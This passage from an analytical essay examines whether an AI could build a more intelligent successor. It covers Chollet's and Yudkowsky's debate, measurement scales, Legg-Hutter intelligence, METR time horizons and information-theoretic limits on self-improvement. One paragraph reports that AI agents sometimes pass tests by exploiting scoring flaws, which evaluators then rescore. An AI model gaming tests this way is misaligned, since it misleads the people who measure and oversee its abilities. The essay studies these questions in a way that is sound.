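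### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, denied that future superhuman AIs could take even the first step of developing AI greater than themselves. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he wrote that they could do this "no more than any of us can." *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) still cites him as a leading critic.

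Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for a situation. A human brain placed in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that improving a system's brain cannot raise its intelligence indefinitely unless its body and environment develop too.

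He also thought that what people can achieve depends mostly on their culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of perhaps 5,000 words, with no reading or writing, and could have done little with their gifts. If achievement depended mostly on brains, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. Only a civilisation, with its books, computers and mathematics, can build a superhuman AI, and it needs a long time to do so. A superhuman AI would contribute to that effort as people do, but couldn't replace it.

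Yudkowsky responded the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He accepts the theorem but thinks it has little bearing on the real world, because it gives equal weight to every possible problem, including the many in which the past doesn't help predict the future. The past usually does help in the real world, and some ways of learning from it work in many more situations than others.

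He illustrates this by predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance does well with one particular coin. A rule devised in the eighteenth century does well with any coin. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next toss at:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this rule gives heads a probability of about two-thirds. But if the coin repeats heads, tails, tails, the rule only estimates that heads comes up a third of the time, while a person sees the pattern and predicts every toss. The rule is more general than the fixed guess, and the person is more general than the rule. Yudkowsky concludes that intelligence can be more or less general even if nothing is intelligent in every possible world. This convincingly answers Chollet's use of the theorem.

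Yudkowsky replies to Chollet's argument about gifted people that human brains are all very similar. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so his life can't show what such a brain could do. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't mean people can't reach the Moon. Chollet could answer that no single person reached the Moon either, and that someone raised without any culture wouldn't build a rocket. But chimpanzees don't build rockets even when they grow up among people, so the brain must matter as well.

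Yudkowsky's main evidence that one system can outdo a civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Its success disproves the general principle that no single system can get further with a problem than civilisation has, and Yudkowsky asks why AI design should be different. One possible reason is that every game of Go ends with a clear winner, which gave the program clear feedback on its play, while a new AI design can take months to test and the results may be ambiguous. Getting better at Go also did not make AlphaGo Zero any better at designing programs.

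Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about speed. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but still have to wait for their experiments, and guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. For that to happen, faster thinking would have to speed up all but about 2% of the work. If it left 10% of the work no faster, as in Thorstad's example, progress could never be more than ten times faster. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky had measured how much of the work faster thinking would leave unchanged.

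Finally, Chollet argued that self-improving systems make roughly linear progress in practice, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns hold them back. He gave science as the closest example. Yudkowsky countered that the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly agreed that science has recently progressed at a steady pace, but he blamed human bureaucracy and didn't expect a single well-organised machine to have the same trouble. The research on chip density suggests that bureaucracy isn't the whole explanation, since maintaining the same rate of progress took many more people.

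In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors mainly because their techne has grown. If designing AI depends mostly on techne, doubling a system's intelligence might add little to its ability to build a successor.

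### Knowing how to make something more intelligent

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang raised a simpler doubt in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a March 2021 *New Yorker* essay. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang examined the fear that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves and concluded that it rests on doubtful assumptions.

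The argument for self-improvement assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system would know how to make a more intelligent one. Suppose somebody had an IQ of 300. Nobody knows how that person could produce someone with an IQ of 350, and they might not know either. If the system that is twice as intelligent as another is in the same position, the process fails at the first step, however intelligent the system is.

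A defender can reply that T doesn't need to know how to make the whole jump. Chalmers's argument works with gains of 10%, and would work with smaller ones if there were enough of them. T could change one part of its training, test the result, keep the change if it helped and then try another. Engineers already improve neural networks this way without fully understanding why they work. Like those engineers, T could copy a program, edit the copy and compare the two, which people can't do with a brain.

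This is a good answer to the demand for a complete recipe, but it assumes that T can tell which changes help and that it won't run out of them. Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find applies to the second assumption.

*Until Its Time Comes*, a response to Chiang's essay, quotes his view that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals.

### Improvement across a whole economy

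The economist Robin Hanson also attributes improvement to civilisation, but he is much less sceptical about how far it will go. He expects machines to become vastly more capable within centuries and thinks this follows from history, without any special argument about machines that redesign themselves. He argues that curing diseases or ending poverty depends mostly on a civilisation's total capacity, not that of one isolated mind.

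By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 100,000 years while people foraged and about every 1,000 years once they farmed. The industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Farming made growth about 100 times faster, and industry made it nearly 70 times faster again. Another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time to two or three months.

Hanson therefore disputes the claim that one system has to make all the improvements, but not the first step, the repetition or even the speed. A chip designer uses software from one company, machines from another and research from universities, and each of these improves partly because the others do. If AI develops in the same way, T could build a better successor, but most of what it used would come from outside, and its competitors could buy much of the same help. Doubling T's intelligence would then speed up the whole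 economy a little without letting T pull far ahead of everyone else.

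## What "twice as intelligent" could mean

Hanson can say that the economy doubles every 15 years because economists can add up its output in money, starting from zero. Intelligence has no agreed zero or unit. Whether one system can be twice as intelligent as another therefore depends on the measure, and some of the best-known measures don't allow the comparison.

### Which scales allow multiples

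In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into types. An ordinal scale only puts things in order, so coming second in a race doesn't mean taking twice as long as the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank whether they are measured in metres or feet.

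Saying that T is twice as intelligent as S requires a ratio scale, but saying that T can build a more intelligent successor requires only an ordinal one. Chalmers's proportionality thesis also requires a ratio scale, because it compares one ratio with another.

IQ is not a ratio scale. Test-makers rank people by their answers and fit the ranking to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. An IQ of 130 means a person did better than about 98% of people. An IQ of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, far more people than are alive. The test-makers could have chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 instead. IQs of 100 and 200 would then become 500 and 1,167, and the second would no longer be twice the first. When Hall writes about an AI with an IQ of 200, or Chiang about a person with an IQ of 300, the number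 can only mean "much more intelligent than anyone".

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Its zero is also a convention, so a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any current measure of AI is even an interval scale. A model that scores higher on a test is probably better at the underlying skill, but one extra point may reflect a small improvement in one part of the scale and a large one in another. If he is right, people can say which of two models is more capable but not by how much.

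Some statements that contain the word "twice" need only an interval scale. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, it now rises by 19. Like "the temperature is rising twice as fast", this comparison makes sense if the points are of equal size. It describes the speed of progress, which a company could double without ever building a model twice as intelligent as the last.

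### The same machines on different scales

Take four systems, each of which built the next. The table scores them on three scales that all put them in the same order.

| Scale | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Logarithm of x (base 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x / (1 + x) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

All three scales measure the same machines. On the original scale, every system is twice as intelligent as its maker. On the logarithmic scale, every system scores one point higher than its maker, so the percentage gains shrink. On the bottom scale, the scores approach 1 but can never reach it.

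If each system built the best successor it could, the proportionality thesis is true on the original scale and false on the logarithmic one. On the original scale, system 3 is twice as intelligent as system 2 (4 against 2), and its successor is twice as intelligent as system 2's (8 against 4), as the thesis requires. On the logarithmic scale, system 3 is still twice as intelligent as system 2 (2 against 1), but its successor is only one and a half times as intelligent as system 2's (3 against 2). So the thesis fails, even though the systems build the same successors as before.

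This is a problem for both sides. A sceptic who shows that gains shrink on some scale hasn't shown that the machines stop improving in any way that matters. A defender can make the thesis true of any series of improving machines by scoring the first machine 1, the second 2, the third 4 and so on, even if each is only slightly better at chess than the last. De Blanc's model number works the same way, except that it adds one instead of doubling. The thesis is substantial only if the scale is tied to something people can check independently, such as how much research a system gets done.

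Current AI measures show the same disagreement. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete at an 80% success rate. By that rule, models that can handle tasks of one, two, four and eight hours might score 150, 155, 160 and 165, so the same progress looks exponential in hours but linear in ECI points. If the rule held far beyond its tested range, a model that scored 300 would be 30 doublings ahead of one that scored 150, and could handle tasks about a billion times as long.

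Growth models of AI research can avoid part of this problem. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli notes that the level of AI technology "has no natural units", so he instead asks how many times the supply of automated research labour doubles when total research effort doubles. Labour and effort both have a true zero, so the answer doesn't depend on how anyone scores intelligence.

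### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that gives every possible agent a definite number. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each environment is a program that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and the total reward in any one environment is between 0 and 1. The intelligence of an agent π is:

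Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit program has half that, so simpler environments count more.

For example, if there were only three environments, with programs 1, 2 and 3 bits long, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. S's expected reward is 0.4 in each, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. T's expected reward is 1.0 in the simplest environment, 0.4 in the next and 0.8 in the most complex, so it scores 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7, which makes it exactly twice as intelligent as S by this measure. But if only the middle environment tests software design, T is no better at design than S, and its doubled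 score gives no reason to expect a better successor.

T's score also can't double again, because perfect rewards in all three environments would add up to only 0.875. The full measure has a maximum too, because the weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1. An agent that scores more than half the maximum can never have a successor twice as intelligent as itself. Starting from 1% of the maximum, scores can double at most six times, and Chalmers's steady gains of 10% would have to stop after 48 generations. On this measure, doubling can't continue forever, but each successor could still score higher than the last forever if the gains kept shrinking.

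An agent that scores near the maximum may still have a lot to learn. An environment with a 1,000-bit program has a weight of 2^(−1,000), a decimal with about 300 zeros before its first nonzero digit. An agent could go from hopeless to perfect in a great many such environments without visibly changing its score. The ceiling is low because of how Legg and Hutter weight the environments, so we can't infer much from it about how useful further improvement would be.

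The zero point is also unclear. Some environments give a reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing scores above zero. Subtracting those rewards from every score would change the ratios between agents.

A deeper problem is that K depends on the programming language used to write the environments, which is called the reference machine. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can start with a translator for the other. But if the translator takes 20 bits, switching can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

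In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as desired. An agent that is optimal for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. For example, suppose an agent always does nothing. Choose a language with a one-bit program for an environment that gives the full reward to agents that do nothing and none to any others. Let the programs for all other environments be so long that their weights add up to a millionth. The idle agent then gets nearly the highest possible score, while an agent that can do mathematics but does not stay idle gets almost nothing.

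Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". It may be true, as a defender could object, that nobody would seriously use such a language and that ordinary ones would rank most agents sensibly. But no theorem identifies which languages are ordinary, and switching from one ordinary language to another could still change "twice as intelligent" to three times or one and a half times. Nobody can calculate the exact score either, because no program can compute K for every environment. Other mathematical measures, such as Samuel Alexander's ranking of idealised machines by ordinal numbers, aren't designed to give multiples.

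### Twice as fast

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), partly a response to Chalmers, Hutter argued that a speed explosion is different from an intelligence explosion. People sometimes treat speed as the obvious way to double a mind because it is measured on a ratio scale, so "twice as fast" has a definite meaning.

His argument depends on what speeds up. If T and its whole environment are simulated on one computer and somebody doubles the computer's speed, T takes the same actions and gets the same rewards as before. T can't notice any difference, because every clock in the simulation has sped up too. An outside observer sees the same events take half the time, so T builds in six months the same successor it would have built in a year. Legg and Hutter's measure counts steps rather than seconds, so it gives T the same score at both speeds.

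If T runs twice as fast but its environment doesn't, T has twice as much time to think between one observation and the next, so it may choose better actions. A chess program with ten seconds per move can examine about twice as many positions on a computer that is twice as fast, and will usually play better. But the extra thinking helps only when the program wouldn't already have found the best move. It also doesn't bring T any more information from the world, so T would still have to wait a month for the result of a month-long experiment.

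So doubling T's speed can make it more intelligent, by an amount that depends on the task, or not at all. This partly explains the disagreement between Chalmers, who excludes extra speed from his original argument, and Loosemore and Goertzel, who count a thousandfold speedup as success.

### The length of task a system can do

Of the measures of AI ability in use, METR's time horizon comes closest to one that can double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster than the person. The scale has a true zero and a unit, and unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, it has no built-in maximum.

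METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains. The curve has this form:

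p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 67% on a one-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task. Doubling h to four hours doubles the task length at each of those success rates.

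Each task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Without this rule, a system could double its horizon just by solving twice as many short problems.

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with a larger set of 228 and recalculated the horizons of several models:

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | 95% interval, new tasks |
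|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and about 61 times on the new ones. The models hadn't changed, so the multiple depends heavily on which tasks METR includes. METR corrected an error in its calculations that March, so these aren't its latest figures.

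Newer models have longer horizons, but the estimates are less certain. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. That is more than double the estimate for Opus 4.5, but the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and overlaps with the earlier model's. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

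On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks than before, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The estimated time for the horizon to double depends on the period measured. METR's January figures were 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow in a year by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17, respectively. Faisal gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November update, which would mean a factor of about 10.

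These doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This is because if every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. The ratio would change if the error depended on the length of the task, for example because METR had timed better programmers on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

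### What a doubled horizon leaves out

Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are a ratio scale for the length of a task but not necessarily for ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30, while above 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system whose horizon doubled from 5 minutes to 10 may hardly have improved.

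An agent's horizon also depends on how cheating is scored. Agents sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and METR's staff look for such runs and rescore them. If an agent solves 40% of eight-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the rest, its success rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure and 60% when it counts as success. The rate would be 50% if METR left those runs out. Its horizon could then be below eight hours, above it or exactly at it, depending on the method. The more often a model cheats, the less useful its horizon is as a measure of what it can do.

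The original tasks were all in software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of computer programs. Horizons also grew exponentially there, but their lengths varied widely, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. A model therefore has many horizons, and one can double while another stays about the same.

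The horizon that matters for the claim about successors is the one for AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Like a Legg-Hutter score, a success rate has a maximum, so this one could double only once more. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. By his calculations, the lengths predicted from test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

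Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to each problem. They take longer than someone who already knows the project, which makes the horizons longer. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam's figures rest on his own adjustments, but it is too large to ignore when using a horizon to predict how well T would do AI research.

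METR's November update included tasks without a clear right answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful tests is a routine part of building a better AI system. A model could double its time horizon on programming tasks and still be unable to design such tests. People would then have to design them for each successor.

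## What a complex environment supplies

T depends on its environment for computers, electricity and any facts that its makers didn't put into its code. If T can't design its own tests, those have to come from the environment too. The informal claim specifies a rich environment for this reason, and Chollet thought no mind could develop far without one. Yet some programs have improved enormously with almost nothing from outside. The easiest way to see what an environment contributes is to start with a system that has none.

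### A program in a closed box

Suppose T is a deterministic program that receives no input, whether from a camera, the internet or a source of random numbers. It can rewrite itself any number of times, and it has unlimited time and memory. Let p be the original program and x the successor it outputs after n steps.

Anyone with a copy of p can recreate x by running p for n steps. The instructions for this consist of p, the number n and a short fixed part that explains what to do with them. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of its shortest program, can't be greater than the length of these instructions:

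K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(n) + c

Here c is the length of the fixed part. K(n) grows very slowly, because writing down n takes at most about log₂ n bits, plus a smaller term that marks where the number ends. Suppose p is a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes, and runs for a billion billion steps. Writing down the number of steps takes about 70 bits, so the complexity of T's successor is at most 1,000,070 bits plus a constant. The successor may take up far more disk space than that, but a program of roughly that length could regenerate it.

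Now open the box, and let d be all the data that T receives. Someone who wanted to recreate the successor would need the data too:

K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + K(n) + c

Data that no program can compress raises the limit by one bit for every bit received. A camera that sends a million bits per second delivers about 86 billion bits in a day. Much of that is new if the camera points at a busy street, but if it points at a blank wall, a short program could produce nearly the same pictures, and the limit hardly rises. A million digits of π add almost nothing, because a short program can calculate them.

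If the environment is a deterministic simulation, it can raise the limit by no more than the length of the simulator's program, even if it runs for a trillion years and fills up with cities. An environment can therefore look very complicated and still supply little information.

In his message of June 2008, Mahoney estimated that a human brain can learn about a billion bits of knowledge, and that the genetic information that builds the brain is about ten million bits. He offered this as an argument for recursive self-improvement, because it suggests that our own code is simple enough for us to understand. But if his figures are right, at least 99% of what a well-educated adult knows came from outside the genes.

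### Mahoney's objection and his model

In the same message, Mahoney listed the closed-box limit among the arguments against self-improvement: "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." A Turing machine is an idealised computer, and strictly, its output can exceed its own complexity by the small terms in the inequality. Mahoney added that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.

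He also worked out a formal model, first drafted that September, which Yampolskiy describes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. A goal is a function that gives every possible output a score. A program has that goal if its score keeps rising as it gets more running time, never falls and never reaches a maximum. Roughly, a program Q improves on P if Q has the same goal and scores higher in the same time. Given the special input −1, each program outputs its successor. The first program is recursively self-improving if this produces an endless series of programs, each improving on the one before.

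A simple series fits this definition. Suppose a program's score is the number it prints. The first program prints its running time, the second prints twice its running time, the third three times, and so on. After 1,000 steps they print 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. On the input −1, each program prints its own code with the multiplier increased by one. Each program outscores its parent forever, and only one number in the code changes, as in de Blanc's machine with the model number.

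Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program in any such series grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This is the closed-box inequality with generations in place of steps. By the millionth generation, the series has added fewer than 30 bits, or about four letters of text. Yampolskiy concludes that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

Mahoney deliberately limited the result to systems that use no outside information. In a September message that Denis quotes, he said he might count books on how to write books as self-improvement, along with the use of computers to design faster computers. He excluded machine learning, human education, evolution and economic development because they draw on information that wasn't available at the start. Those exclusions cover nearly everything that has become more intelligent. Mahoney's logarithmic limit therefore doesn't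 apply to a child at school or to an AI company that trains each model on new data from the world.

### Why complexity is not capability

Yudkowsky accepted the inequality in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) but denied that a system needs more Kolmogorov complexity to become more capable.

He imagined a program that simulates evolution. It makes 10^44 organisms compete (one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth) and prints the winner. The winner is no more complex than the program, because running the program again would produce it. Yet it may be far better at surviving than the organisms the simulation started with, so ability can rise without a rise in complexity. If somebody then made a few million random changes to the simulated biology, its complexity would shoot up, but its ability to survive would probably fall, because random changes are much more likely to harm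 an organism than to help it.

A better program can also be shorter. Suppose T predicts the path of a thrown ball by looking up the nearest of 10,000 stored measurements, each with a small random error. Its successor might use the formula for the curve instead, which would take less space and give better predictions.

A version of the objection that circulated online in 2023 would rule out this example. It assumes that T is already the shortest program that predicts the world as well as it does. Any better predictor then has to be at least as long, so T has almost no room to write one without outside information. The logic is sound, but people don't write programs that are the shortest possible for what they do. Nobody could even check whether a large program was the shortest, because no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. The shortest program might also take a million years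 to make a prediction, and a longer one that took a second would then be a great improvement.

Running time also explains the flaw in another argument that Yampolskiy presents as a possible proof of impossibility. If a program can't solve a problem until it rewrites itself, the argument goes, then the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. By this reasoning, a child who could learn long division can already do it. Yudkowsky mocks a similar argument by pointing out that it would make Einstein's mother a great physicist. If T needs a year to build a successor that can then answer a question in a second, T could already answer the question only in the sense that it could produce an answer after a year.

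Yudkowsky also considers a more technical objection, based on the halting problem. No program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. A program that gets this right for all programs up to a certain size must itself be about as complex as that size. The objection is that a system therefore has to take in information from outside to get better at mathematics. He replies that complexity only sets a maximum, and that real programs would fall far below it. He would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 internal states could solve the halting problem for all machines with 50. Outside information could raise the maximum, but that wouldn't improve a system that is nowhere near it.

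He also doubts that observations could teach a system much mathematics that it couldn't have worked out for itself. With enough memory, a closed system could write out every observation it might make, along with its response to each. He accepts that observations are useful for learning facts about the system's particular world, such as where it is among the stars. If somebody tosses a coin in another room, T cannot work out by thinking how it landed, and neither can any successor it builds.

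This reply defeats the claim that a closed system can't improve, but it gives much less reason to think that a real closed system would improve very far. Yudkowsky's main example is a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which civilisations arise and become brilliant at mathematics. Nobody has a computer that could run it, and he acknowledges that a mind on a laptop might be more limited. With a finite computer, outside data can be useful even when T could have derived it. For example, reading a theorem in a textbook adds little to the Kolmogorov limit, but it may save T a century of calculation.

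### What AlphaZero learned from the rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, used the same self-play method to learn chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. Its programmers gave it the rules and a learning algorithm but no examples of human play. An untrained copy plays more or less at random, and a fully trained one plays far better than any person.

The closed-box inequality fits AlphaZero almost exactly. Someone with the training code, the rules, the starting value for the random-number generator and the number of games could regenerate the trained program on a computer that repeats calculations exactly. The trained network contains tens of millions of numbers, but its complexity exceeds that of the untrained program by little more than the bits needed to write down how many games it played. For 40 million games, that is fewer than 40 bits. The rules and the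 learning algorithm had already determined everything AlphaZero would learn, so those bits contain none of its knowledge of chess.

Training let AlphaZero find good moves faster. A program could find the best move from the rules alone by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, but no computer could ever complete that search for chess. AlphaZero did a great deal of calculation during training and stored the results in its network, so it could later choose a strong move in seconds. This is a large improvement by any ordinary standard, and it required almost no new information.

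AlphaZero did need a way to tell winning from losing. A LessWrong post, *the singularity has an eigen limit*, compares it with a system that learns only from its own output and scores that output by its own estimate of what is good. AlphaZero also generates its own games, but the rules determine who has won, whatever the network predicted. The post uses "exogeneity" to mean the degree to which the signal that drives learning comes from outside the system's influence, and AlphaZero's exogeneity is high. If its own predictions had also decided who won, it could have become more and more confident in bad moves.

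AlphaZero received almost no outside information, but it had an independent test of its play. Mahoney's rules would exclude the program because its designers chose that test, even though the test is only a few pages of fixed game rules. AlphaZero shows how little outside help a program can need to improve. Like AlphaGo Zero, however, it got better only at playing games, so it isn't an example of recursive self-improvement.

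### A limit that complexity does set

A program's complexity limits its capability in at least one respect. A predictor is a program that reads a sequence of bits one at a time and guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. In 2006 Shane Legg, who later devised the universal intelligence measure with Hutter, proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

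For any given predictor, the proof constructs an infinite sequence that defeats it. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 in a tie. It first guesses 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 and the next bit is 1. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor gets every bit wrong, although a person would recognise the pattern at once.

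A program can produce the defeating sequence using only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. For example, a predictor with a complexity of 1,000 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity only slightly above 1,000 bits.

Combined with the closed-box inequality, this sets a limit that Yudkowsky's examples don't overcome. If T starts with a complexity of a million bits and receives no outside information, it can never turn itself into a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of two million bits. More computing time doesn't help, and neither does seeing more of the sequence, since the predictor in the proof already sees all of it so far. A rule for revising the predictor doesn't help either, because the rule counts as part of the predictor.

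The limit matters less than it first appears to, because "every sequence" includes sequences constructed to defeat T. To do research on AI, T has to predict the results of its experiments, and nothing suggests that those results are systematically the opposite of what T expects. The theorem is compatible with a million-bit program being able to learn every pattern a scientist would ever meet, or hardly any of them. It does show that no short program could be intelligent in the fully general sense of being able to learn every pattern.

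### Information and access to it

Kolmogorov complexity measures single objects. The data-processing inequality is a similar limit for probabilities. The mutual information of X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits that Y provides about X. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that Z depends on Y but has no other connection with X. Then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

For example, somebody tosses a fair coin and T receives a report that is right 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. T can analyse the report for years, or build a brilliant successor to analyse it, but neither will be right more than 90% of the time. With three independent reports of the same quality, T could go with the majority and be right 97% of the time without becoming more intelligent.

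In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Hector Zenil and colleagues discuss what this means for self-improvement. They accept the inequality but point out that it puts the same ceiling on every method, so it can't show which will get closest. They imagine a list in which exactly one position contains a 1. With 1,024 positions, the list holds 10 bits of information about where the 1 is. A program with time to look at only half the positions gets 5.5 bits on average, while one that can look at all of them gets the full 10. The list is the same in both cases, so the extra computing power makes more of its information usable without creating any.

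Their first experiment tests this idea on a small scale. They built 11,250 simple rules for generating sequences of bits and picked 48 as targets. Programs received the first 16 bits of each sequence and predicted the next 64. One method searched for rules that fitted those 16 bits and averaged their predictions. Its accuracy rose to about 75% as the researchers allowed it to search longer rules. A small neural network trained on the same 16 bits was 54% accurate, when guessing would give about 50%. But the search method had a large advantage, because its list of candidates included the correct rule and the network had no such list.

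A second experiment started with only 8 bits and ran for 14 rounds. In each round the program accepted one more bit as evidence, and the three versions differed in where that bit came from:

| Source of the new bit | Accuracy at the end | Correct rule found | Average rounds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 54% | 2% | 14.7 |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99% | 88% | 7.3 |
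| The true sequence, where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

The averages count a failure as 15 rounds. In all three versions, the program's chosen rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so this agreement was not a sign of progress.

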